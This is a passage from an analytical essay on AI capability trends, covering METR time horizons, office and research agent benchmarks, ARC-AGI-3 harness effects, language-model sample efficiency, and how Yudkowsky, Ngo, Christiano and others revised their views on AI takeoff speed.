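| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than Ord's account predicts, but it should do better than predicted on very long ones. This strengthens Marcus's objection for short tasks and weakens it for long ones. However, the 28% figure is an extrapolation, and the 50% horizon was uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

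Other models fit Ord's account better. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint drafted largely by AI tools, estimates a β of 1.11 for GPT-5 on the older tasks. By that estimate, GPT-5's 80% horizon is 29% of its 50% horizon, close to Ord's 32%. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was only 9%.

People also show a large difference between the two horizons. Zhao cites an estimate by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted curves with a shape parameter to success rates. A shape of 1 means a constant risk of failure, and a lower shape means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton put people at about 0.37 and leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Opus 4.5's two horizons correspond to a shape of about 0.48, which is closer to the human figure. Suppose a person with a shape of 0.37 and a model with a shape of 0.75 both succeed half the time at one-hour tasks. The person would be less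 reliable than the model at five-minute tasks, but would succeed at about 20% of ten-hour tasks, compared with about 2% for the model.

### Tasks of the same length

Success may decline slowly because the risk of failure falls during a task. A model that has not failed in the first hour may have understood the problem and found an approach that works. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his constant-risk hypothesis and wrote that the risk declines as a task goes on.

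However, the same curve can arise if the risk never changes within any task but some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Among the attempts still going, the average risk of failure is 28% in the first hour but only 10% in the fifth. The risk falls because the model has already failed most of the riskier tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are at safer ones. Zhao proves that METR's success curves alone can't separate these explanations.

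When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

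So a model with a 50% success rate doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each task. If it did, three attempts at a task would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, the figure is only about 63%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks GPT-5 always fails. But a user who knows which tasks it always solves can rely on it for those.

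Zhao used repeated attempts to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task, and found no evidence that it does. For five leading models, the risk seemed to rise, as it would if small errors built up. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed with METR's data, and it could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need for it. For now, differences between tasks are the better-supported explanation for the slow decline. A short 80% horizon is then partly another sign of jaggedness, because the model fails some tasks that people finish in half an hour.

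### Desktop work, freelance projects and research

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's list of differences: a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely does much damage. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since software engineers do some work of this kind. But METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

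*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested agents, models that can take actions on a computer, on 108 office workflows. The typical workflow involves several programs and takes a person about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark launched in June, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the workflows, although Opus 4.6 could already complete well over half of METR's software tasks that take people about as long.

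Part of the low score comes from strict marking. A workflow counts as complete only if it gets a perfect final score (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). An agent with a 92% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would complete only about 19% of workflows. The interface matters too, because most agents in the official results could only click and type like a person, while *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets its agent run commands directly. But the errors are consistent with weak memory and self-monitoring. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists problems with keeping track of constraints and of information found along the way, and with checking the result. The 20.6% score predates GPT-6 Astra, which may do much better.

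Scores on freelance work were even lower. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested agents on 240 real projects from 23 fields of digital work, and the agents automated fewer than 3% of them. The result shows a large gap between tidy tests and paid work in October 2025, but it is a poor guide to late 2026, since even Opus 4.5 came out after the test.

Research projects show most clearly which parts of long tasks are hard for models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who had written the papers then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but METR reported a similar result in its November update.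 It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which doesn't obviously take a long time. A lack of judgment could therefore explain both the research and the philosophy results without any special weakness at long tasks.

METR has also compared models with people on a task that allows partial success. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made it more than 20 times faster. Each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people become the cheaper choice above a budget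 of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. At the same rate, $3,300 would pay for about 21 hours of human work. These numbers are very rough, especially since people had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but the best models seem to have been competitive on this task up to the equivalent of about two or three days of human work, and then fell behind.

### Length or kind of work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates for tasks from the company's own research, which are closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

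A curve like METR's, fitted to these rates with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps show that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that at 80% success OpenAI's horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The same rough curves support his claim about growth, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but these lengths are so far below the ones OpenAI reported that the estimates could easily be wrong.

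But Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well, while METR timed people who were new to theirs, so the same task could take two hours on OpenAI's scale and most of a day on METR's. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. On the other hand, OpenAI's results may overstate what agents can do, because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

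In OpenAI's figures, success depends more on the kind of work than on its length. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Writing such code is software engineering, so some kinds of work remain hard even in the field that suits models best.

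The best models can do a day or two of self-contained software work about half the time if there is a clear test of success, so it is out of date to describe AI in general as weak at long tasks. They have not shown that they can do this work reliably, and they always fail some much shorter tasks. AI is still weak at office workflows and open research questions, at least for the models tested up to the summer of 2026. On research questions, the main obstacle seems to be judgment, since agents could work for six days and finish all the engineering without finding an answer.

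## How much experience do models need to learn something new?

An AI agent can work on one project for days and take almost nothing it learned into the next one. Yet the same model can work out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves. Whether AI learns slowly or quickly depends on which of these quantities you measure:

- the data that developers use in all of a model's training
- the examples that a finished model needs in its prompt to do a new task
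- the experience that a finished model needs, after its release, to gain a skill that lasts

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Suppose someone invents a card game tomorrow. A person might learn it in an evening and still know how to play a month later. A model might play well after reading the rules and a few sample hands, but only because it has already trained on an enormous amount of text. It will also have to read the rules again in a new conversation. The model is sample-efficient if we count only the sample hands, but very inefficient if we include its training.

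### A person's words and a model's words

Suppose a person hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years, and from the age of eight also reads for an hour a day at 240 words a minute. That comes to about 146 million words heard and 63 million read, or 209 million in total. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says that current language models typically train on trillions of words. DeepSeek, for example, reported using 14.8 trillion tokens to train DeepSeek-V3, which is about 11 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. That is about 53,000 times as many words as the person heard and read. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1,100 for GPT-3.

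The figures for the person are rough, but doubling them would still leave a ratio above 25,000. More importantly, the ratio overstates how much more text a model needs to reach one person's level, because the model learned dozens of languages, case law and organic chemistry, which nobody learns from 209 million words.

A common reply is that babies don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped their brains. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, about as much as 125 million words of text. Adding that to the person's total lowers the ratio only to about 33,000. But megabytes may be a poor measure of what evolution supplied. A short learning rule can help more than a large amount of text, and evolution selected such rules over an immense number of lives. The genome is perhaps more like a network's design and training program,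 which are also short and took a long search to find.

The senses supply much more raw information. By one estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 20 years, at 16 waking hours a day, one eye would send about 525 terabytes, which is more than the roughly 60 terabytes of text used to train DeepSeek-V3. But most of what we see is nearly identical to what we saw a moment earlier, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without sight. Sight therefore can't explain most of the difference in how many words people and models need.

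### Training models on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits models to about as much language as a person learns from. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". The organisers' text for the Strict track includes 29 million words of speech addressed to children, as well as children's stories and film subtitles.

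Entrants may show a model the same text up to about ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limits on total exposure as 1 billion words for the larger collection and 100 million for the smaller. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for limiting repetition. Models in the 2024 contest improved with more passes, which favoured teams with more computing power, and it is implausible that a child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

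Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first contest that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. In 2025, the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training goal. Many teams instead tried putting the material in a helpful order, like a school curriculum, but this was less effective. More computing power didn't always improve results.

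In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth contest, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a model that beat the official baseline, a small GPT-2 network, on eight of nine tests in the 100-million-word English track. The model also had the track's highest score on a test of basic knowledge about the world, 59.54%, where guessing gets about 50%. A model trained on about as many words as a child encounters seems to learn a lot of grammar but not much common sense, which children presumably learn largely by moving around and handling things.

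BabyLM also shows that learning from examples in a prompt depends on earlier training. The 2025 organisers considered replacing some extra training with prompts, but concluded that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite research by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the parts of a network needed for this kind of learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 9 to 18 times as many words as our imaginary person meets in 20 years.

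### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills. This measure considers how well the system does on new tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. AlphaZero, for example, played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. Someone who plays ten games a day for 20 years plays 73,000. AlphaZero became the better player, but the person learned far more from each game.

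ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and can only press a few keys or click on a cell. The games involve objects, shapes, simple physics and characters with goals, but no words or numbers, so facts about the world are little help. The designers also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

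The score penalizes extra moves because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates using few moves with learning efficiently. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. At launch, the human standard was the second-best player. By April, ARC Prize was using roughly the median of the players who finished the level, which is easier to match.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50% under the revised scoring. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. On the same day, ARC Prize also recorded a 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The two GPT-6 Astra scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves.

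With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long it replaces the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize tested both with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
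|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly with the Provider Adapter harness even at the lowest effort setting, but with the Standard harness, the highest setting didn't make up for the lost reasoning.

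OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When its reasoning was kept and older messages were summarised, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text.

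The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide what to write down. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do in products that use these features. Chollet accepts general settings like these if they are open to every customer and weren't built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the Provider Adapter harness. That objection is a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9% score, but GPT-6 Astra still learned the games.

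Even the lower score may be better than an average person's. People can solve every game only in the sense that at least two of about ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and ARC Prize says that the private games, which it used to test GPT-6 Astra, are harder for people too. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people.

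### What the number of moves leaves out

Chollet's definition takes account of what a system learned before the test, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves within the game. If a company had trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model would need few moves in a new one. This is a realistic concern. ARC Prize believes leading models had seen a lot of data from its earlier grid puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without being told it.

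Some evidence also suggests narrow practice with the newer games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when one game combined rules in a less familiar way. This doesn't show what Anthropic trained the model on, and nobody has published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Many people also come to the games with years of video game experience.

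Sometimes part of the skill comes from the people who wrote the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got older models to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games without changing any weights. But they tested the system themselves, and they reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result. Harnesses can also be too specialised. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness that researchers at Duke University built.

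GPT-6 Astra's efficiency also applies only to the number of moves it makes. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers less than $18 for a game they completed. The games are also much simpler than most of life, because their rules are fixed and the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model improves from one game to the next, because the model's notes last for only one game. When the game ends, GPT-6 Astra has the same weights as when it started.

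Continual learning means acquiring new skills over time without losing old ones. Developers could let a model's weights change after every conversation, but training a model on one skill can damage another, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Millions of people may also share the same model, so a lesson from one user could change the answers everyone else gets, or reveal private information. Developers would also need to repeat safety tests daily if the model changed that often.

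Developers use notes and long contexts instead. A program can save what the model wrote about a project and put it in the next prompt, which works well for facts and instructions. In OpenAI's July test, the model's context could hold 175,000 tokens, or about 131,000 words. Our imaginary person hears and reads that many words in about four days. Once the context is full, the software has to summarise or drop older text. Some skills are also hard to put into notes, just as swimming is hard to learn from a book.

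But notes can be more powerful than they sound. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols as the game became harder. A later copy of the model could in principle reuse such programs without information about how the first copy developed them, which would make them a kind of lasting skill stored outside the weights.

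Some systems do change a model's weights during a test, by training it briefly on the few examples that come with a puzzle. This approach, known as test-time training, helped a system reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and the winners of the 2025 competition used it with a small model to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2. So a handful of examples can change the weights in a useful way. But these systems only have to solve grid puzzles, and it doesn't matter if the model forgets everything else.

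The 2026 gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from better models and better handling of context, not from continual learning. To demonstrate continual learning, researchers would have to teach a model one task after another for months, then show that it learned the later tasks faster and could still do the earlier ones without its notes.

### Did anyone try to use less data?

Models may need so much data partly because developers had little reason to use less. Text from the internet was easy to get, and AlphaZero could generate as many games as its developers wanted. Most of the effort went into other goals, so the amount of data models have used doesn't show that neural networks can't learn efficiently. The networks' small size may also contribute. The main BabyLM baselines have about 120 million weights, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and larger networks usually learn more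 from the same data.

Size alone probably won't close the gap, though. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are about 0.083 and 0.163. If we halve the data, the last term rises to 0.198, and the model needs about five times as many weights to reach the same error. Even with infinitely many weights, it would need about 23% of the original data to reach that error.

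The formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once, and nobody can check it at infinite size. It also describes only one type of network and one training method. The BabyLM results suggest that other designs and training goals can do better, but the teams trying them have tiny budgets compared with OpenAI's or Google's. If good text becomes scarce, large companies will have a much stronger reason to try these alternatives too.

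## How did AI-risk thinkers revise their views after GPT-3 and GPT-4?

Yudkowsky once imagined AI going from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so. GPT-3, released in 2020, was hard to place on that scale because it wrote fluent paragraphs about almost anything but got most four-digit sums wrong.

### Yudkowsky and Ngo in 2021

Late in 2021, Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 at length with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published their written conversations.

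Ngo and Yudkowsky first discussed whether GPT-3 counted against Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, since Amodei had helped build GPT-3 and seemed to have predicted something like it. Yudkowsky had expected AI to advance more slowly and text like GPT-3's to require deeper thinking. But he didn't believe that developers could match a person simply by enlarging GPT-3 to 300 trillion weights, about 1,700 times as many as it had.

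He also revised his view of the human range, saying that the interval from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader as a target than I used to think". His evidence was that DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best, even after DeepMind had found a method that improved with more computing power. The concession was small because it covered only the top of the range, which Go programs had needed more than 30 years to reach from beginner level.

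Yudkowsky said he had also changed his view of human evolution since writing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Some papers suggested that natural selection had acted very quickly on people over the last few thousand years, so there might be real differences in cognition between people. He called this a "more gradualist line of thinking" because it meant that AI had further to go to reach someone like the mathematician John von Neumann.

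He was also less happy with the village idiot as a reference point. He said the stereotype is of a damaged general intelligence with particular gears missing. This is similar to Grace's broken rocket car, and it weakens the drawing for the same reason.

Yudkowsky kept the rest of his view. He thought AI was taking less and less time to cross the human range, since Go had taken less time than chess. He said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run companies but were still not much good at science.

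Ngo found a tension in this. He expected AI without general intelligence to become better at research than a village idiot, while Yudkowsky expected such AI to remain worse than human scientists. If both were right, the limit of its abilities would fall between the village idiot and Einstein. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the gap is as small as the drawing suggests. Yudkowsky answered that the limit was probably below the village idiot, which Ngo thought was a strong prediction.

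Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on a test to compare GPT-3's intelligence with a person's. Ngo proposed comparing it with someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky called that bar "super high" and said GPT-3 was far below it. GPT-3 had read more widely, but he thought many people at that level could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if they were paid well enough, which GPT-3 couldn't do. Ngo suggested letting people study an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He said it would be fairer to give people a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and see whether they could write convincing new ones.

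Yudkowsky even allowed that a later model might hold its own against an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. New results, such as GPT-6 Astra's proofs of unsolved Erdős problems, are a better test. But these proofs are in mathematics, which both men expected to need less deep thought than science. Ngo predicted that mathematics would be like Go in this respect, and Yudkowsky said he had the same sense.

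So far the order they expected looks right. AI has held humanlike conversations for some years without being much good at open-ended research, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 got stuck on open research questions. Yudkowsky's "quite weird" situation has only partly arrived, though, because nobody would describe these models as ambitious enough to run their own companies.

Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out being surprised by a system that does science by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". Later models that reason at length before answering look like a step in this direction, but we can't easily tell whether their thoughts are shallow in the sense he meant.

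Ngo had changed his mind too. He used to find it fairly compelling that AI would leap ahead because humans had. After looking into how humans did it, he concluded that a sudden growth of culture was partly responsible, which wouldn't happen again when developers train AI. He moved partway back after discussing with Yudkowsky what it would take to invent nanotechnology. He became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump, but he also expected general intelligence to take longer to arrive, with more time for narrow AI to do interesting things first.

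### Christiano and the olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff was Paul Christiano, who had led language model safety research at OpenAI. Christiano believed that before AI could double the economy in a year, there would be AI that could grow it by, say, 50% in a year. He thought the gap was likely to be years, not months or decades.

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

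Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on world output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. He thought companies would find it easier to make money in lightly regulated areas than to build houses or practise medicine with AI, so even very profitable products wouldn't change much else. Ngo suggested that progress would be smoother because people would do whatever AI couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen, but thought it would produce industries in which people did most of the work and AI did one thing.

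Part of the debate was about how much to learn from the history of technology. In a transcript with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he was confused by the argument that innovations almost always have a low impact. There may be an undiscovered algorithm that can do scientific reasoning as well as a person without huge amounts of computing. Whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and it isn't obvious why the history of other inventions would be evidence about it. One possible answer is that history still shows how inventions usually arrive. If earlier, worse versions nearly always come first, the algorithm probably won't appear in its final form while everyone else has nothing like it.

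Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question to bet on, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was more likely than Christiano did. Christiano lost the bet in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

The result favours Yudkowsky, but how much it should change our minds depends on how far apart their probabilities were. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 10%, the event favours the first by only two to one. A gold medal is also below the top of the human range, since roughly a tenth of the contestants win one, and competition mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. AI got better at it sooner than Christiano expected, but may not improve at everything else in the same way.

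In 2025, one reader who reviewed part of the debate thought Christiano had done mildly better overall. Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI, and smoother improvement in coding. The reader found it hard to be sure, because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. In the conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky had said his view of the future didn't tell him which abilities would come before AGI.

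Christiano seems to have moved towards expecting a faster takeoff since then. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, reported having spoken to him a few days earlier and said he now gives a slow takeoff, as he defines it, only a 40% chance.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Christiano expects AI to cross the human range quickly. AI has improved for years without a visible jump in world output. If it goes far beyond people in the next few years, output may not have time to double over four years first. The takeoff would then count as fast even though AI had spent a long time in the human range. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen wishes people would rely less on the labels "fast" and "slow", which he finds very unclear and not very natural. Christiano's case shows why, since someone can switch labels without changing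 their mind about how AI improves.

### Fluent language came first

After GPT-4, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI admitted that neither of them had predicted AI would become so good at language so early, before it could match people at general science. The colleague said this had updated some of their models of AI.

The update is about the order in which abilities arrive, so it affects the generality claim more than the speed claim. If one underlying ability produced both language and science, you would expect a machine that writes well about physics to be able to do physics too. The colleague denied that the early progress in language made AI any easier to control, because MIRI had never thought the problem was machines' poor understanding of language. MIRI had said so explicitly in a 2014 research agenda.

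*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviewed Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster and argued that people gave his estimates too much weight. After a long discussion, the critic listed several things to change in a second version, including the general conclusion about deference, which the critic would now leave out or argue for more fully.

### The exchange of 2025

In 2025, the X user julianboolean wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism."

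He added three points in his defence:

- It was one of the few matters on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and he had won. (He presumably meant the olympiad.)
- The stretch made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey.
- Models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is about how long it had been since GPT-3. But if models reached the bottom of the range only in 2024, they had been crossing it for little more than a year. The second and third points therefore seem to measure different periods. Both figures are minimums, because nobody thought that AI had reached Einstein's level overall by 2025. Even a single year is twelve times as long as the month he once imagined.

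The percentage is a reasonable defence of the drawing, which showed relative distances and had no dates. If AI spent 70 years below the village idiot and crosses the human range in ten, the human range is a short part of the journey. But this treats every year as an equal distance. Companies have probably spent far more on AI in the last five years than everyone spent in the previous 70, so the human range would look much longer if we measured it in money or computing power. A percentage of AI's history also doesn't show how long people have to prepare, because that depends on the number of years and not on the age of the field.

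The date when AI reaches the bottom of the human range is just as debatable. In the LessWrong discussion that followed, one commenter asked whether AI was yet as good as the worst professionals at doing a whole job without help. The commenter suspected that in many professions it wasn't, even where AI did most of the separate tasks better, but that it probably was in therapy and tutoring. By this test, AI enters the human range at a different time in each profession. Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky to explain why "apparently a village idiot" was a sensible description of these programs at all.

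Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had started that discussion. He welcomed Yudkowsky's reply because he had long considered the claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and those around him being "super wrong" about AI. As far as he knew, they had never publicly addressed the error, though the claim had looked more and more clearly wrong over the previous eight years. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had made the mistake, how correcting it changed his other views, and how long he now expected AI to take to get from one level of intelligence to another.

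Adam Scholl, another participant, was confused by this, because he had understood the original essay to mean that familiar differences in intelligence tell us little about how large differences could be. He asked what evidence from the last eight years bore on that claim. Shlegeris immediately conceded that he had been sloppy. He had read Yudkowsky as admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next, and he now thought this reading was unreasonable. He agreed with the essay as Scholl described it, though he wished Yudkowsky had been clearer. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own essay in the same way.

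Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that Shlegeris had been right the first time and didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky had meant that his own estimate of how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein" was wrong. He hadn't thought that either of them was talking about the range above Einstein.

Yudkowsky therefore gave up part of the speed claim. He didn't say that the range of intelligence above Einstein was smaller than he had thought, or that AI would improve slowly once it passed the best humans. He also left most of Shlegeris's questions open. "Youthful idealism" only partly explains why he expected AI to pass through the human range quickly, and he didn't give a new estimate of how much time remained.

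### What had people actually predicted?

Shlegeris's quick retreat shows how hard it was to agree on what the old claim had been. Several participants remembered it as very strong. One who had worked at MIRI had understood Yudkowsky to mean that, within days, weeks or months, AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. This person thought many predictions made around MIRI at the time only made sense on that assumption.

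Others quoted the phrase "weeks or hours" from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, and an old illustration of a hard takeoff by Scott Alexander, who was describing the worries of Bostrom and others. In it, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

People were still arguing about this in 2026. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled being asked, around 2018 or 2019, why a fast takeoff seemed implausible. The commenter had answered that the implausible part was a "seed AI" that improved itself within days or months before anyone had built anything comparable. People now said they had never predicted this, only that they couldn't rule it out. The commenter wasn't sure whether that was true, but knew that deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions. Someone else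 pointed to Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, which takes no position on the speed of takeoff and stresses being ready for the fastest plausible case.

Both memories have support. The chapter hedges, but he did think "weeks or hours" was likely at some point in AI's development, so readers could reasonably take it as a forecast.

### Who saw no need to revise?

Scholl didn't revise his view, since he had never taken the drawing to be about speed. He also argued that the old debates about takeoff were mostly about AI far more advanced than anything in 2025. World output hadn't doubled in four years, or even visibly changed, so he said that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't begun and there had been little chance to see how fast it would be. Another participant answered that takeoff had begun in an unexpected form, with programs that weren't AGI but had abilities most people would once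 have thought required it. People used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence.

Others thought the verdict was premature. One commenter argued that the best language models had barely reasoned until December 2024, and that two systems had won gold at the olympiad eight months later. If AI reached Einstein's level within a couple more years, the commenter said, the drawing would have aged very well. Some replied, correctly, that even if that happened, a few years was still much slower than what Yudkowsky had talked about.

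One defender of the drawing compared the gap between the village idiot and Einstein to the gap between Meta's Llama 4 and GPT-5. These models had broadly similar designs and training but clearly different abilities, much as Yudkowsky had said of people's brains. The comparison supports his claim about design, which his critics mostly accepted, but not his inference that AI would therefore cross the human range quickly.

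A commenter at the other end rejected that inference completely and admitted to having been "stupid about this in 2022". The commenter now thought that people's abilities vary widely and that the similarity of their brains is basically no evidence about how fast AI will pass them. Grace took this position in 2015, and it goes further than Yudkowsky's concession, because he didn't say which step in his argument had failed.

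### Restatements in 2026

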